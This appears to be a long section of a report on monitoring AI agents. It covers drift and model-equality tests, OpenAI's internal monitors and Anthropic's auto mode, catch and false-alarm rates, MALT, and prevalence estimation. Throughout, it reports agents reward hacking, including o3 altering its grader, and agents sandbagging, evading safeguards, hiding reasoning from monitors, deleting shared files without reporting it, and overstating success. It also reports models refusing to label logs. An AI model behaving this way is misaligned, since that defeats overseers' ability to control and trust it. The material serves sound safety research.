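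Having too few anchors can also lead a developer to blame the agent for a change in the grader. In another simulation, the grader became much stricter, and the falling scores set off the main alarm before the smaller anchor set showed that the grader had changed. The method wrongly blamed the system under test in 48 of 60 cases on the first dataset. Li recommends waiting for a set number of further results before deciding whether the grader or the system has changed.

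Once the anchors show that the grader has changed, the developer can use the new grader to regrade the stored transcripts from the earlier round. This puts both rounds on the same scale, even if the old agent no longer exists. The anchors also need to be updated occasionally, because a two-year-old set may contain none of the failures that matter now.

### Checking the comparison itself

A finding of "no change" is informative only if the test could have detected a change. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, proposes calibrating an evaluation in two steps. The evaluator first compares two samples from the same model, which should show no difference, and then deliberately changes a model by known amounts to see how small a change the test can detect. An evaluator who later finds no change can report how large a change the test might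 have missed.

Kaplan tried to detect changes in the behaviour of two small open-weights models after training them further on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. Most of the noise came from the models' own variation, so adding questions improved precision more than using a better grader would have. A grader's constant biases also largely cancel in a before-and-after comparison. In a preliminary run, an overall score covering seven kinds of behaviour did not change, although the models had become clearly more self-interested. Developers should therefore compare each kind of behaviour separately and correct for the number of comparisons.

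The settings used in testing also have to match those in real use. When one of the models could reason before answering, its answers looked unaffected even if three quarters of the advice in its extra training had been harmful, but with reasoning off, it behaved steadily worse as the harmful share grew. If a company tests an agent with reasoning on and later turns reasoning off to save money, a change that the tests didn't show could appear in real use.

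### Detecting a silent change from outside

Customers who use a model over the internet usually cannot inspect its weights. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that serve their own models. None published enough information for an outsider to verify that the model being served was the same one that underwent safety evaluations. Only two published a central list showing which fixed version each general model name currently refers to.

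An outsider can still collect answers to a set of prompts, repeat the prompts later and compare the two samples. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed an early general method for this. They measured the similarity *k* of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which both have the same token (a word or part of a word). Answers to different prompts have a similarity of zero. For *N* reference answers *x* and *N* new answers *y*, the test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is

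MMD = [Σ *k*(*x*, *x*′) + Σ *k*(*y*, *y*′)] / [*N*(*N* − 1)] − 2 Σ *k*(*x*, *y*) / *N*²

The first two sums cover pairs of different answers within each sample, and the last covers pairs with one answer from each sample. If the model has not changed, answers are about as similar between the samples as within them, and the result is close to zero. Suppose a model used to answer a prompt with "A" or "B" equally often, and now answers "A" 90% of the time. The average similarity is 0.5 within the old sample, 0.82 within the new one and 0.5 between them, so the MMD is about 0.5 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.32.

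To judge whether such a value could be due to chance, the tester shuffles the answers between the samples many times and checks how often the shuffled data give a value at least as large. With about 10 answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as compressing the model's weights. It flagged 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models in summer 2024 as differing from the weights Meta had released. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) later found much lower power against compressed versions of smaller models, and warned that differences in serving software can produce false results.

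Newer tests are cheap enough to run continuously. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) looks for prompts on which a model is almost equally likely to begin its answer with either of two tokens. Even a tiny change in the weights can shift those probabilities, so a few repeated answers are enough to detect it. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest one that uses only a model's answers. Over 23 days it detected lasting changes in 8 of 53 commercial services, and a provider's public change log confirmed one of them. Hourly checks would have cost about $0.52 per service per year.

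These tests do not identify the cause of a change or show whether it matters for safety. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared a model's choices among letters, numbers or colours, and found that a different system prompt or setting could trigger an alarm even when the model was the same. An alarm is therefore a good reason to repeat the safety evaluation, but not evidence that the agent has become dangerous. The absence of an alarm is also limited evidence that safety is unchanged, since a company could weaken a filter on dangerous requests without affecting how the model picks a colour.

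## How one AI system monitors another

Tests sample an agent's behaviour only at intervals. Finding out what it does the rest of the time means reading its transcripts, and agents produce far more text than people can read. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that when METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, it had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. If the average was one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours for each transcript and about 32 working years for all of them. METR used AI models for much of the analysis, at a cost of about $400,000. By the end, OpenAI was letting METR process 400 million tokens a minute, enough to go through 1,300 transcripts of that average length once in under four minutes.

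Agents also act so quickly that they can delete a database before anyone opens the transcript. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that agents working at superhuman speed and scale will be costly to monitor, and that some of their work, such as business decisions for an online shop, is hard to evaluate. An AI monitor can help with the speed and scale, but it may be no better than a person at judging business decisions.

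### From evidence to response

Suppose a company asks an agent to fix a fault in its billing software. As the agent works, other software copies the agent's actions, and often the rest of the transcript, to the monitor. The monitor also gets an instruction that describes what counts as misbehaviour, such as getting around a restriction or doing something the user didn't allow. The monitor returns a suspicion score, say from 0 to 100, often with a short explanation. An agent that repaired the fault and ran the tests might score 3, while one that deleted the failing test and told the user everything now passed might score 85.

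How the scores rank the runs matters most. *Lightweight Restraints for Powerful Agents* (2026) describes how researchers test the ranking in AI control, the study of using agents safely even if they try to cause harm. They give the agent an ordinary main task and, in some runs, a harmful side task to pursue in secret. People can audit only a small share of the actions, so the monitor is useful only if it ranks runs with a side task above almost all runs without one.

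The company then sets a threshold. If it has 20,000 runs a day and its reviewers can read 40, it can choose the score that only 0.2% of runs exceed. A lower threshold would catch more bad runs, but reviewers would also get more harmless ones. The company should recheck the threshold whenever it updates the agent or the monitor, because a small rise in the scores of ordinary runs could turn 40 cases a day into 400.

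A run above the threshold can be logged, sent to a human reviewer, paused or blocked. Logging does little harm when the monitor is wrong, but it doesn't prevent anything. Logs also let the developer compare models. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more severe misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. A pause gives a person time to check the run. The monitor that OpenAI built for its long-running model can stop a session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI made the first version cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt less. Blocking is the only response that reliably stops an action before it happens, but it is also the most disruptive when the monitor is wrong. A company can use several thresholds, for instance logging a run at 50, sending it to a reviewer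 at 80 and stopping it at 95.

### What a monitor can read

The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* summarises an institute report based partly on 25 expert interviews. It lists four kinds of evidence: external actions, the chain of thought, internal activations and communication between agents.

External actions, such as commands, file changes and web requests, are the most direct evidence because they cause the harm. But the same action can be right or wrong depending on its purpose. For example, deleting a folder is fine if the user asked for it. The experts disagreed about whether monitoring actions, together with safeguards such as blocking and undoing them, will be enough to prevent harm.

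An agent's chain of thought can reveal its purpose before it acts. This is useful only while the chain of thought reflects what the agent is doing, and it may be becoming less reliable. Tomek Korbak of OpenAI wrote that monitoring the chain of thought "has no good substitute now" and that he was deeply worried about its decline, according to the technology news site The Stack. Astra can also control its written reasoning to make detection less likely if it is told about the monitoring or instructed to evade it. Future models might reason entirely in their internal state, which would remove this evidence. The experts UK AISI interviewed disagreed about whether such designs will become dominant.

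Developers can make this evidence less reliable by rewarding an agent during training for avoiding the monitor's flags. The agent may then learn to hide the flagged behaviour instead of stopping it.

Internal activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier that looks for a pattern in them. In its simplest form, it takes a list of activations *h* and computes

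score = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w* · *h* + *b*))

where developers fit the weights *w* and the constant *b* on examples they have already labelled as good or bad. The model has to compute *h* anyway, so the probe adds very little cost. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and probes that detect it in real time. Goodfire sells monitors, so it has a commercial interest in this result. A probe also gives a reviewer only a number, without an explanation, and a customer who uses a model over the internet usually can't see its activations.

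When a job is spread over many agents, communication between them matters because a monitor that reads only one agent's transcript may see just a harmless part of a harmful plan. The agents that attacked Hugging Face left an unsanctioned message board, which METR had to study from about 1.2 million file fragments.

### Single actions or whole runs, before or after

A monitor that judges one action at a time can be fast and use little compute, and it works well when the action is plainly dangerous. But it can miss a plan whose steps each look acceptable, as in the long runs at OpenAI. A monitor that reads the whole run can assess where the steps are leading, but it has much more to read.

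The cost rises steeply if the monitor rereads the run before every action. Suppose a run has *n* actions and each adds *k* tokens to the transcript. Reading the finished transcript once takes *kn* tokens. Rereading everything so far at each action takes

*k*(1 + 2 + … + *n*) = *kn*(*n* + 1)/2

If a monitor rereads the whole transcript after each of 200 actions, and each action is 500 tokens long, it reads about 10 million tokens in total, compared with 100,000 if it reads each action once. Developers can reduce the computation by storing the model's results for text that hasn't changed, or by leaving out parts of the transcript.

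Reviewing a run afterwards doesn't delay the agent, so a company can use a slow, thorough monitor and compare related runs. But a review can't retrieve a file the agent has already published. Checking each action before it runs can prevent the leak, although it makes the agent wait. A two-second check on each of 200 actions adds nearly seven minutes to a run. *Lightweight Restraints for Powerful Agents* therefore lists a low false-positive rate, low delay and low cost as the requirements for such a monitor, and names two in use, Anthropic's auto mode and the auto-review feature of OpenAI's Codex.

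A quick check can stop the most dangerous commands while a slower one looks for patterns across the run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists blocking safeguards and monitoring as separate measures, alongside alignment training and sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what an agent can reach.

### OpenAI's internal monitoring

In March 2026 OpenAI said it monitored 99.9% of the traffic from its internal coding agents using GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of its most powerful models at the time. The monitor read everything the agent had read and done, including the chain of thought, and the more serious cases went to people within 30 minutes. That is too slow to stop a single bad command, but it may be fast enough to interrupt a run that lasts for hours.

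The monitor found agents disguising commands to get past safeguards, using other copies of a model to avoid restrictions, and trying to upload files to the public internet. In a few cases, an agent's replies contained hostile instructions aimed at the user. OpenAI attributed most of the misbehaviour to agents being too eager to finish the user's task, and had found no real cases of sabotage, scheming or deliberate underperformance. The monitor had also flagged everything employees reported on their own, but this is a fairly easy test, since employees are most likely to notice obvious misbehaviour.

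OpenAI attributed the missing 0.1% mainly to unusual or local setups. METR's outside estimate of coverage for the summer was lower, at roughly 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic, a broader category than coding, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026).

By October the single monitor had become a system with several layers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists them in order: activation probes, a model that reviews the agent's work, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. Such a system can run checks that need few resources on almost everything and reserve the resource-intensive ones for suspicious cases. An investigative agent can also look for evidence outside the transcript, for example by checking whether a file the agent described as temporary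 was shared.

In a layered system, a case that an early layer dismisses may never reach the later ones. If the first layer catches 95% of bad runs, and the second and third each catch 90% of those they receive, only 77% of bad runs reach a person (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90). If a company publishes the catch rate of only one layer, readers can't tell what share of bad runs the whole system catches.

Besides extending the monitoring to training runs and evaluations, OpenAI includes safeguards for outside customers' use of Astra in the October post.

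### Anthropic's auto mode

Claude Code originally asked users to approve commands and file changes by default. They approved 93% of the requests, and Anthropic worried that many users had stopped paying attention. Auto mode gives most of these decisions to a monitor. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a version in which the monitor ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Fixed rules first allow actions that can do little damage, such as reading files, searching text and editing files inside the project, where users can review the changes. The monitor checks other actions, including most commands and web requests, before they run. The monitor reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so the agent can't talk the monitor into approving something. It also removes tool results, because a web page or file might contain an attacker's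 instructions. A separate probe scans those results and warns the agent if they look like an attempt to take control of it.

The monitor's instruction has a fixed part, which explains how to work out what a command would really do and what the user has authorised. Customers can adjust three other parts: which systems to trust, what to block and which exceptions to allow. The default settings contain more than twenty blocking rules, covering actions such as destroying data, disabling logs and skipping safety checks. The monitor has to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised. A request to "clean up old branches", for example, doesn't authorise the agent to delete the copies that colleagues share.

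The monitor first makes a quick decision on whether to block an action, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it would block the action, it reviews the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
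|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick check, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also clears about one in nine of the overeager actions that the quick check had caught, which lowers the catch rate from 93.4% to 83%. The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 cases, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to.

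With a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 200 checked actions has about a 55% chance of at least one mistaken block, if the errors are independent. Auto mode therefore lets the session continue after a block. The agent receives the reason for the block and an instruction to find a safer approach without trying to get around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, a person takes over. If nobody is available, the program stops.

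Agents can pass work to other agents, which is a problem for a monitor that relies on the user's wishes. The second agent gets its instructions from the first, so every task looks as if the user had requested it. Auto mode therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over. When the second agent returns its work, the monitor reviews everything that agent did, in case it was misled by something it read.

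In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for most individual and team plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom received one clearly dangerous request among the ordinary ones. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. But users approve 97% of requests in normal use, so testers who approve out of habit are a realistic comparison. Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

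Anthropic also had Apollo Research insert artificial attacks into real coding runs. The monitor's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more information, including whether a code repository was public and whether it contained unsaved work. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the improved monitor caught about half of those the original had missed, and missed about 2% of those the original had caught.

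A third test, by Trajectory Labs, is weaker evidence that the monitor works. None of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded without auto mode, so the monitor had almost nothing to prevent.

### Direct reading, questioning and debate

OpenAI's March system and auto mode both use direct reading, in which a monitor reads the evidence and gives a verdict. Another approach is to question the agent about what it did and compare its answers with the transcript. This can expose inconsistencies, but the agent may lie or misremember. In a debate, one model argues that the run was harmful, another argues that it was harmless, and a third acts as judge. In the "blind" version, the judge reads only the arguments, not the transcript.

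*No One Monitor Fits All* (2026) compared five monitoring strategies, including forms of questioning and debate, across five models and two types of task. It scored them by AUC, the chance that a monitor rates a random bad run as more suspicious than a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). No strategy was best for every model and task. GPT-5 did well with direct reading alone, while blind debate raised GPT-4o's score by 0.31. The smaller GPT-4o-mini gained less from any strategy.

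Blind debate had the highest average across the models, even though the judge never read the transcript. On reward-hacking tasks, the agent's reasoning could mislead a judge who read the transcript. Anthropic similarly found, when it built auto mode, that adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the monitor worse at catching overeager actions. The longer transcript may have been harder to read and given the agent's account more influence.

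OpenAI nevertheless gives its monitor the full transcript, which makes sense because the monitor looks for signs of bad intent, and these may appear only in the agent's reasoning. Auto mode has to decide whether the user authorised an action, and what the agent says about that is mostly a distraction. Auto mode improved when given facts that software can look up, such as whether a repository is public, and got worse when given the agent's own explanations.

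Even with these results, debate isn't the natural choice for everyday use. It takes at least three model responses instead of one, a serious drawback if the agent has to wait. It may also add little to a strong monitor and may not improve a very weak one enough. It makes sense for a company to compare strategies on its own tasks with the model it plans to use.

### A strong monitor or a trusted one

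A monitor from the same family as the agent, and about as capable, can follow difficult technical work and spot subtle faults. But it may also have the agent's blind spots, and if the agent were secretly working against its developer, a monitor built the same way might help hide this. *Lightweight Restraints for Powerful Agents* describes a different protocol, "trusted monitoring", which it attributes to Greenblatt and colleagues. The monitor is a weaker model that developers trust not to cause harm, and people audit the actions it rates as most suspicious. A weaker model is easier to trust but more likely to misunderstand what it reads, and the small gains for GPT-4o-mini suggest that a clever strategy won't make up for weaker understanding.

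OpenAI mainly uses its strongest models as monitors. One of its researchers said in March that the company took the risk of collusion seriously, but that most of the misbehaviour it saw came from a fixation on finishing the task. A monitor's ability to understand the work matters more for catching that problem than its independence does. Relying on the strongest models would be harder to defend if OpenAI began to find agents with hidden long-term goals.

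OpenAI also has several monitors, including older models, read each run in case one catches a problem that another misses. Suppose a strong monitor catches 80% of bad runs and an older one catches 60%. If their misses are independent, together they catch 1 − (0.2 × 0.4), or 92%. If the older model catches only runs that the strong one also catches, the total stays at 80%. Its false alarms still add to the reviewers' work, so an extra monitor is worth having only if it finds bad runs that the others miss.

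## How much AI monitors catch and how many false alarms they raise

A monitor's catch rate is the share of bad runs it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless runs it flags. The usefulness of these flags also depends on prevalence, the share of all runs that are bad. When bad runs are rare, reviewers can spend most of their time on false alarms even if the monitor is good.

### Why an accurate monitor can swamp its reviewers

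Suppose a company has a million transcripts, of which 1 in 1,000 is bad. Its monitor catches 98% of the bad transcripts and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bad runs | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Harmless runs | 49,950 | 949,050 | 999,000 |
| All runs | 50,930 | 949,070 | 1,000,000 |

Only 980 of the 50,930 flags (about 2%) are correct. If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each flag, checking them all would take about 8,500 hours, or more than four years of full-time work. The monitor classifies about 95% of the transcripts correctly, but a monitor that never flagged anything would classify about 99.9% correctly, so accuracy is a poor measure when bad runs are rare.

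The flags still carry information. A flagged run is about 19 times as likely to be bad as a run picked at random, and only about 1 in 47,000 unflagged runs is bad. For a catch rate *c*, a false-positive rate *f* and a prevalence π, the share of flags that are right is

*c*π / [*c*π + *f*(1 − π)]

When bad runs are rare, half of a monitor's flags are correct only if its false-positive rate is about as low as the share of runs that are bad. In the example, the false-positive rate would have to fall from about 5% to about 0.1%.

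The same monitor can therefore work well on one agent and badly on another. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports tests by the AI safety firm Gray Swan in which GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of scenarios and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. With the monitor from the example, about 14% of the flags on GPT-6.2 Astra would be right, compared with 97% on Gemini 3.8 Flash.

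### What a stricter threshold gains and loses

The number of bad runs that a stricter threshold lets through depends on how far apart the monitor's scores for bad and harmless runs are. The table assumes that both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, spaced so that the monitor catches 98% of bad runs at a 5% false-positive rate. The counts are again for a million transcripts, including 1,000 bad runs.

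| False-positive rate | Catch rate | Bad runs caught | Harmless runs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 27% | 99.9% | 999 | 270,000 | 0.4% |
| 5% | 98% | 980 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 91.5% | 915 | 9,990 | 8.4% |
| 0.1% | 73% | 730 | 999 | 42% |
| 0.01% | 49% | 490 | 100 | 83% |

Lowering the false-positive rate from 5% to 1% removes 40,000 false alarms but misses 65 more bad runs. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the harm those runs could do. If they are exaggerated progress reports, the company can accept missing them. If any one of them could leak customers' records, it may prefer to keep the 5% rate and handle the extra alarms. The monitor would still miss 20 bad runs at that rate, and catching 19 of them would add another 220,000 false alarms.

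### Reward hacking and sandbagging

Tests of monitors have focused on reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good result through an unintended shortcut, and sandbagging, in which it deliberately underperforms. Hall and Thompson describe a case of reward hacking in which OpenAI's o3 had to build a system for solving programming contest problems. It found that it shared some software with the grader, and altered the scoring so that every answer passed. Other shortcuts don't involve a grader. In one Gray Swan scenario, an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

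An agent might sandbag to hide a dangerous ability or to sabotage its assigned work. It could make plausible mistakes, give up early or refuse on a pretext. Reward hacking usually leaves evidence in the agent's code or commands, but a sandbagged answer can look just like an honest failure. The agent's reasoning may then be the only evidence of sandbagging in the transcript.

### METR's labelled transcripts

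To measure a catch rate, researchers need transcripts whose correct verdict they already know. In October 2025, METR published MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), a collection of 10,919 runs by 21 models on 403 software and research tasks, mostly from METR's own evaluations (METR, 2025).

| Type of run | Number | Where the runs came from |
|---|---:|---|
| Reward hacking | 103 | Ordinary test runs |
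| Giving up early | 32 | Ordinary test runs |
| Other suspicious behaviour | 49 | Ordinary test runs |
| Sandbagging and similar | 1,505 | Runs in which METR told the model to misbehave |
| Harmless, reviewed | 1,014 | Ordinary test runs |
| Presumed harmless | 8,229 | Ordinary test runs that nobody reviewed fully |

A few runs have more than one label. METR found the reward hacking by looking for odd scores, searching for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", and using AI models to sort transcripts. Contractors and METR staff then reviewed all the runs labelled as bad and the 1,014 harmless ones.

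METR estimates that 6% of the runs presumed harmless are mislabeled. Even a perfect monitor would flag those runs and appear to have a false-positive rate of about 6%. METR sensibly reported its monitors' results only on the reviewed runs.

The search of ordinary runs found no severe sandbagging, so METR instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag without getting caught. It often mentioned these instructions in its reasoning, which would have made the sandbagging trivial to detect. METR therefore had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite such remarks as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's own wishes, changing "I'm supposed to sabotage this task" to "I want to sabotage this task". METR put all the reasoning through the same editing process so that the monitor could not identify the sandbagging runs by signs of editing.

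The monitors read each transcript in pieces, with the first five messages repeated in every piece for context, and gave a score from 0 to 10 with a reason. GPT-5 did best, with an AUC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. METR estimated that its researchers could handle a false-positive rate of about 5% during an evaluation. At that rate, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. Hiding the agent's reasoning from the monitors made little difference for reward hacking but lowered their performance on sandbagging. Rewriting the reasoning to be vague, shortened, rambling or multilingual hardly affected the results.

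The monitors missed some obvious cheating. One agent, told to speed up a program, instead tampered with the clock that timed it. The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the run a score of 0 and praised its valid optimisations. During an earlier evaluation, METR had also found, by other means, a few obvious cases of reward hacking that its monitors had failed to flag. It had used one simple prompt for every model and expected better prompts to help. The monitors also rarely gave intermediate scores, which limits how much a company can gain by adjusting the threshold.

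These rates are imprecise because the samples are small. With about 100 examples of reward hacking, a catch rate of 87% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 80% to 92%. Uncertainty about the false-positive rate is a bigger problem if misbehaviour is rare. Even a monitor that flagged none of the 1,014 reviewed harmless runs could, by the rule of three, have a false-positive rate as high as 0.3%, or about 3,000 false alarms in a million harmless runs. MALT is therefore too small to establish that a monitor is good enough for settings where only 1 in 1,000 runs involves misbehaviour.

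The sandbagging results also need caution because an agent told to sandbag may do it more clumsily than one with its own reasons. METR calls many of the prompted examples obvious, and expects that real sandbagging could be impossible to detect from a single transcript. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses evidence that a model companies already use sandbagged without being told to. Researchers could learn more about monitors from a modest number of such cases than from another thousand prompted ones.

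### The rerun with newer models

In October 2026 Hall and Thompson repeated METR's tests with five models as auditors. They reused GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano from the original study and added GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They kept the prompt as close to METR's as possible to make the results comparable. At a 5% false-positive rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. All of them flagged o3's altered scoring as reward hacking, but they missed some trickier cases.

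OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* gives more exact figures for the study. GPT-5 caught 98% of the reward hacking, and catch rates for sandbagging ranged from 71% to 81%. There were 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, so 40% of the flags were right. That is a far better ratio than in the million-transcript example, probably because bad runs were more common. A monitor with a 98% catch rate and a 5% false-positive rate would produce this ratio if about 3.3% of runs were bad. If 1 in 1,000 runs were bad, the same monitor would raise about 102,000 false alarms for every 2,000 catches.

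The improvement on reward hacking is hard to interpret. GPT-5 was also METR's best monitor, for which METR reported 87%, so a better model cannot explain the gain. METR publicly released only 7,179 of its transcripts, so a different mix of cases could account for some of the gap. A year of new models seems to have made very little difference on sandbagging, which fits METR's view that some of the evidence is not in the transcript.

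Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 could not serve as auditors because they refused to label the logs, although Hall and Thompson suspect that a reworded prompt would have worked. A company that builds a monitor on such a model has to decide how to handle refusals. If its software treats a refusal as "no flag", the run goes unchecked. Refusals could also be most common for transcripts with dangerous content, where a check matters most. The safe choice is to count refusals separately and send those runs to a different model.

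Hall and Thompson also added a second dataset, which covers risky behaviour by agents working for real users. MALT's tasks come with clear instructions and usually a score, but real users often don't say what they want. It can then be a matter of judgement, for both people and monitors, whether an agent has cheated.

### How far the catch rates carry over

Results also vary with the kind of transcript. Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*, combined reward-hacking examples from eleven public datasets and tested six inexpensive models on six of those datasets, including MALT. The best models were right about 93% of the time. But four models had catch rates 25 to 28 percentage points lower on the two datasets with long runs of tool use than on the others. Those two datasets also differ in their tasks and in how people labelled them, so length alone may not be the cause. The study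 left out transcripts of more than 32,000 tokens, so it did not test any as long as some of the runs in the Hugging Face attack, which were millions of tokens long.

With the same threshold for every model, false-positive rates in that study ranged from 2.2% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 35.3% for GPT-5 Nano, which tended to give high scores to everything. A company that replaced Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite with GPT-5 Nano and kept the old threshold could get about sixteen times as many false alarms.

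A monitor's catch rate also depends on what the surrounding software does with its verdicts. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand. People read the transcripts of 100 test conversations and confirmed 23 separate defects, such as mishandled order confirmations. The automatic check that could fail a conversation had flagged none of them. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the AI judge had written notes about possible faults in 125, but its scoring form had no category for most of them, so it filed nearly all under "brand voice". The automatic check did not use these scores and failed a conversation only after a crash or a broken fixed rule, a problem that a test of the judge alone would have missed.

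### Estimating how common misbehaviour is

Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are not a feasible way to catch nearly every instance of misbehaviour, but are extremely useful for estimating how common it is. An estimate is easier in one respect, since nobody has to know which flags are right. The share of runs that the monitor flags, *q*, consists of correct flags and false alarms:

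*q* = *c*π + *f*(1 − π)

Solving for the prevalence gives

π = (*q* − *f*) / (*c* − *f*)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which comes from medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for AI judges, with *c* and *f* estimated from a sample that people have labelled, called a calibration set.

The correction works well when the behaviour is common. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used it to estimate how many add-on packages for agents contain security weaknesses. A classifier flagged 26.1% of the packages. On 200 packages that people had checked, it caught 82.5% of the vulnerable ones and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the others. The corrected estimate is (0.261 − 0.058) / (0.825 − 0.058), or 26.5%, which is close to the original figure because the misses and false alarms almost cancelled out. If the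 true false-positive rate were one percentage point higher, the estimate would fall only to about 25.5%.

The rate of a rare behaviour is much harder to estimate. In the million-transcript example, the monitor flags 5.093% of runs, and the formula gives (0.05093 − 0.05) / (0.98 − 0.05) = 0.001, the correct rate. But if the false-positive rate were actually 4.9% and the company still assumed 5%, the monitor would flag about 4.99% of runs and the estimate would fall slightly below zero. If the false-positive rate were actually 5.1%, the estimate would roughly double, to 0.2%. To know the false-positive rate to within a tenth of a percentage point, the company would need people to label about 180,000 harmless transcripts.

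Lee and colleagues include this uncertainty in the confidence interval. If the monitor reads *n* runs and people have labelled *m*₀ harmless and *m*₁ bad ones for calibration, the approximate standard error is

√[*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + (1 − π)² *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + π² *c*(1 − *c*)/*m*₁] / (*c* − *f*)

With a million runs and a prevalence near zero, the middle term is by far the largest. A calibration set with MALT's 1,014 reviewed harmless runs gives a 95% interval of about 1.4 percentage points either side of the estimate. That is precise enough to measure misbehaviour that occurs in 10% of runs, but not in 0.1%. Running the monitor on more transcripts would not help, because the uncertainty comes from the calibration set. Hall and Thompson's conclusion therefore holds for fairly common misbehaviour, but a monitor with a 5% false-positive rate cannot measure rare misbehaviour in this way.

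The correction also needs a monitor that reacts to the behaviour. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that if *c* is close to *f*, the denominator is close to zero and small errors become very large. In the extreme case, the coffee brand's automatic check flagged nothing, so no formula could recover the number of defects from its output.

For rare misbehaviour, people can check a sample of the flags instead of assuming a false-positive rate. Suppose the company reviews a random 2,000 of its 50,930 flags and finds 38 bad runs. It can then estimate that the monitor caught about 970 bad runs, give or take 300, with far less work than labelling 180,000 transcripts. This estimate is a lower bound because it leaves out the bad runs that the monitor missed. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, reports its rates as lower bounds for the same reason. Dividing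 by the catch rate corrects for the misses, and an error in the catch rate has a limited effect on the estimate. If the monitor caught only half of the bad runs, the true number would be about twice the count.

Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, used AI judges on 8,600 real coding sessions from a public dataset and from the research group Transluce's own work. The judges flagged 1.9% of the public sessions for severe cases of agents weakening monitoring or review without permission, and 1.8% for agents badly overstating their success. If the judges had wrongly flagged even 1% of harmless sessions, about half of these cases would have been false. Zhang refined the judges' instructions by checking flagged cases by hand. Transluce's own sessions offer some further reassurance, because the judge for weakened oversight found severe cases in 0.0% of 3,671 sessions,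 so its false-positive rate there can't have been much above 0.1%. The rate could still be higher in the public sessions if those users give their agents different kinds of work.

Monitors are better at detecting changes in rare misbehaviour than at measuring its level. If the error rates stay the same, the change in the share of flagged runs is (*c* − *f*) times the change in prevalence, so the company only needs rough values for *c* and *f*. Suppose the prevalence rises from 0.1% to 0.2% between two months with a million runs each. The monitor would flag about 930 more runs in the second month, roughly three times the standard error of the difference. The company could detect the rise but might not be able to tell whether it was from 0.1% to 0.2% or from 0.3% to 0.4%.

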